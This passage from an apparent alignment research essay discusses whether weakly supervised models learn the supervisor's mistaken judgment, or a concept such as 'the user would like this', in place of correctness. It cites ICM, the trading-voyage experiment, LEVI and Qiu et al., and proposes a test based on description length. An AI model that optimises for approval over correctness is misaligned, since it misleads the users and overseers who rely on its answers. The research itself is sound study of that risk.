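ICM's results are some evidence that human judgment isn't always the most salient concept. On the blog posts, human annotators were right 60% of the time and ICM 79.7%, so its labels can't have followed the annotators' guesses closely. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, ICM nearly matched training on correct labels. But the prompts in both cases asked for a fact, and ICM used no labels that contained human mistakes. In weak supervision, the student is trained on thousands of mistaken labels, and each one is evidence that the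 concept to learn is the supervisor's judgment.

### Whether generative fine-tuning can raise the wrong concept

Further language-model training raises the salience of concepts that help predict the text, and the target concept may not be one of them. For example, whether a user liked the last reply helps predict their next message, so training on conversations that include that message could make "the user would like this" more salient. That would help a reward model meant to predict users' preferences, but it would strengthen a rival concept if the target is whether the reply is correct.

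The 2023 reward-modeling experiment was a poor test of this risk because its text contained no judgments by the small reward models that served as supervisors. Generative fine-tuning therefore gave the student little opportunity to learn to predict those judgments. When people are the supervisors, the task text may well include their writing and opinions.

In the closest test, Baines and colleagues' experiment with trading voyages, documents about maximizing profit led a model to learn the profit rule from labels that fit the charter rule equally well. If a developer had wanted the model to learn the charter rule, those documents would have made the wrong concept salient, and the labels would not have revealed the error. However, the researchers wrote the documents to promote one rule, and ordinary task text is rarely so one-sided.

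Later fine-tuning on correct labels might not undo the damage. *LEVI* (2024) uses the result that, in linear models, a pretrained weight on a misleading feature survives fine-tuning on data where that feature is absent. The feature's value is zero there, so its weight doesn't affect the loss and training doesn't change it. To correct the weight, the developer would need examples where the feature is present but predicts the wrong label, like Lovering and colleagues' counterexamples.

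Qiu and colleagues report that training on human preferences has a related effect. They used models of different sizes to score the coherence of answers from eight models, and compared the scores with the eight models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots. As the scoring model grew, its scores matched the ratings better if it was a base model than if it had been trained to be helpful and safe. This suggests that later training can change which answers a model scores as coherent, but eight models are too few to establish it, and the ratings are themselves human preferences.

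A direct test would measure the description lengths of the correct labels and the supervisor's labels before and after generative fine-tuning. Lovering and colleagues proposed testing causation in a similar way, by training a model on an intermediate task to change how extractable a feature is and then fine-tuning the model on the target task. If generative fine-tuning shortens the description length of the supervisor's labels much more than that of the correct labels, the student should copy more of the supervisor's mistakes, even though correctness has also become easier to learn.
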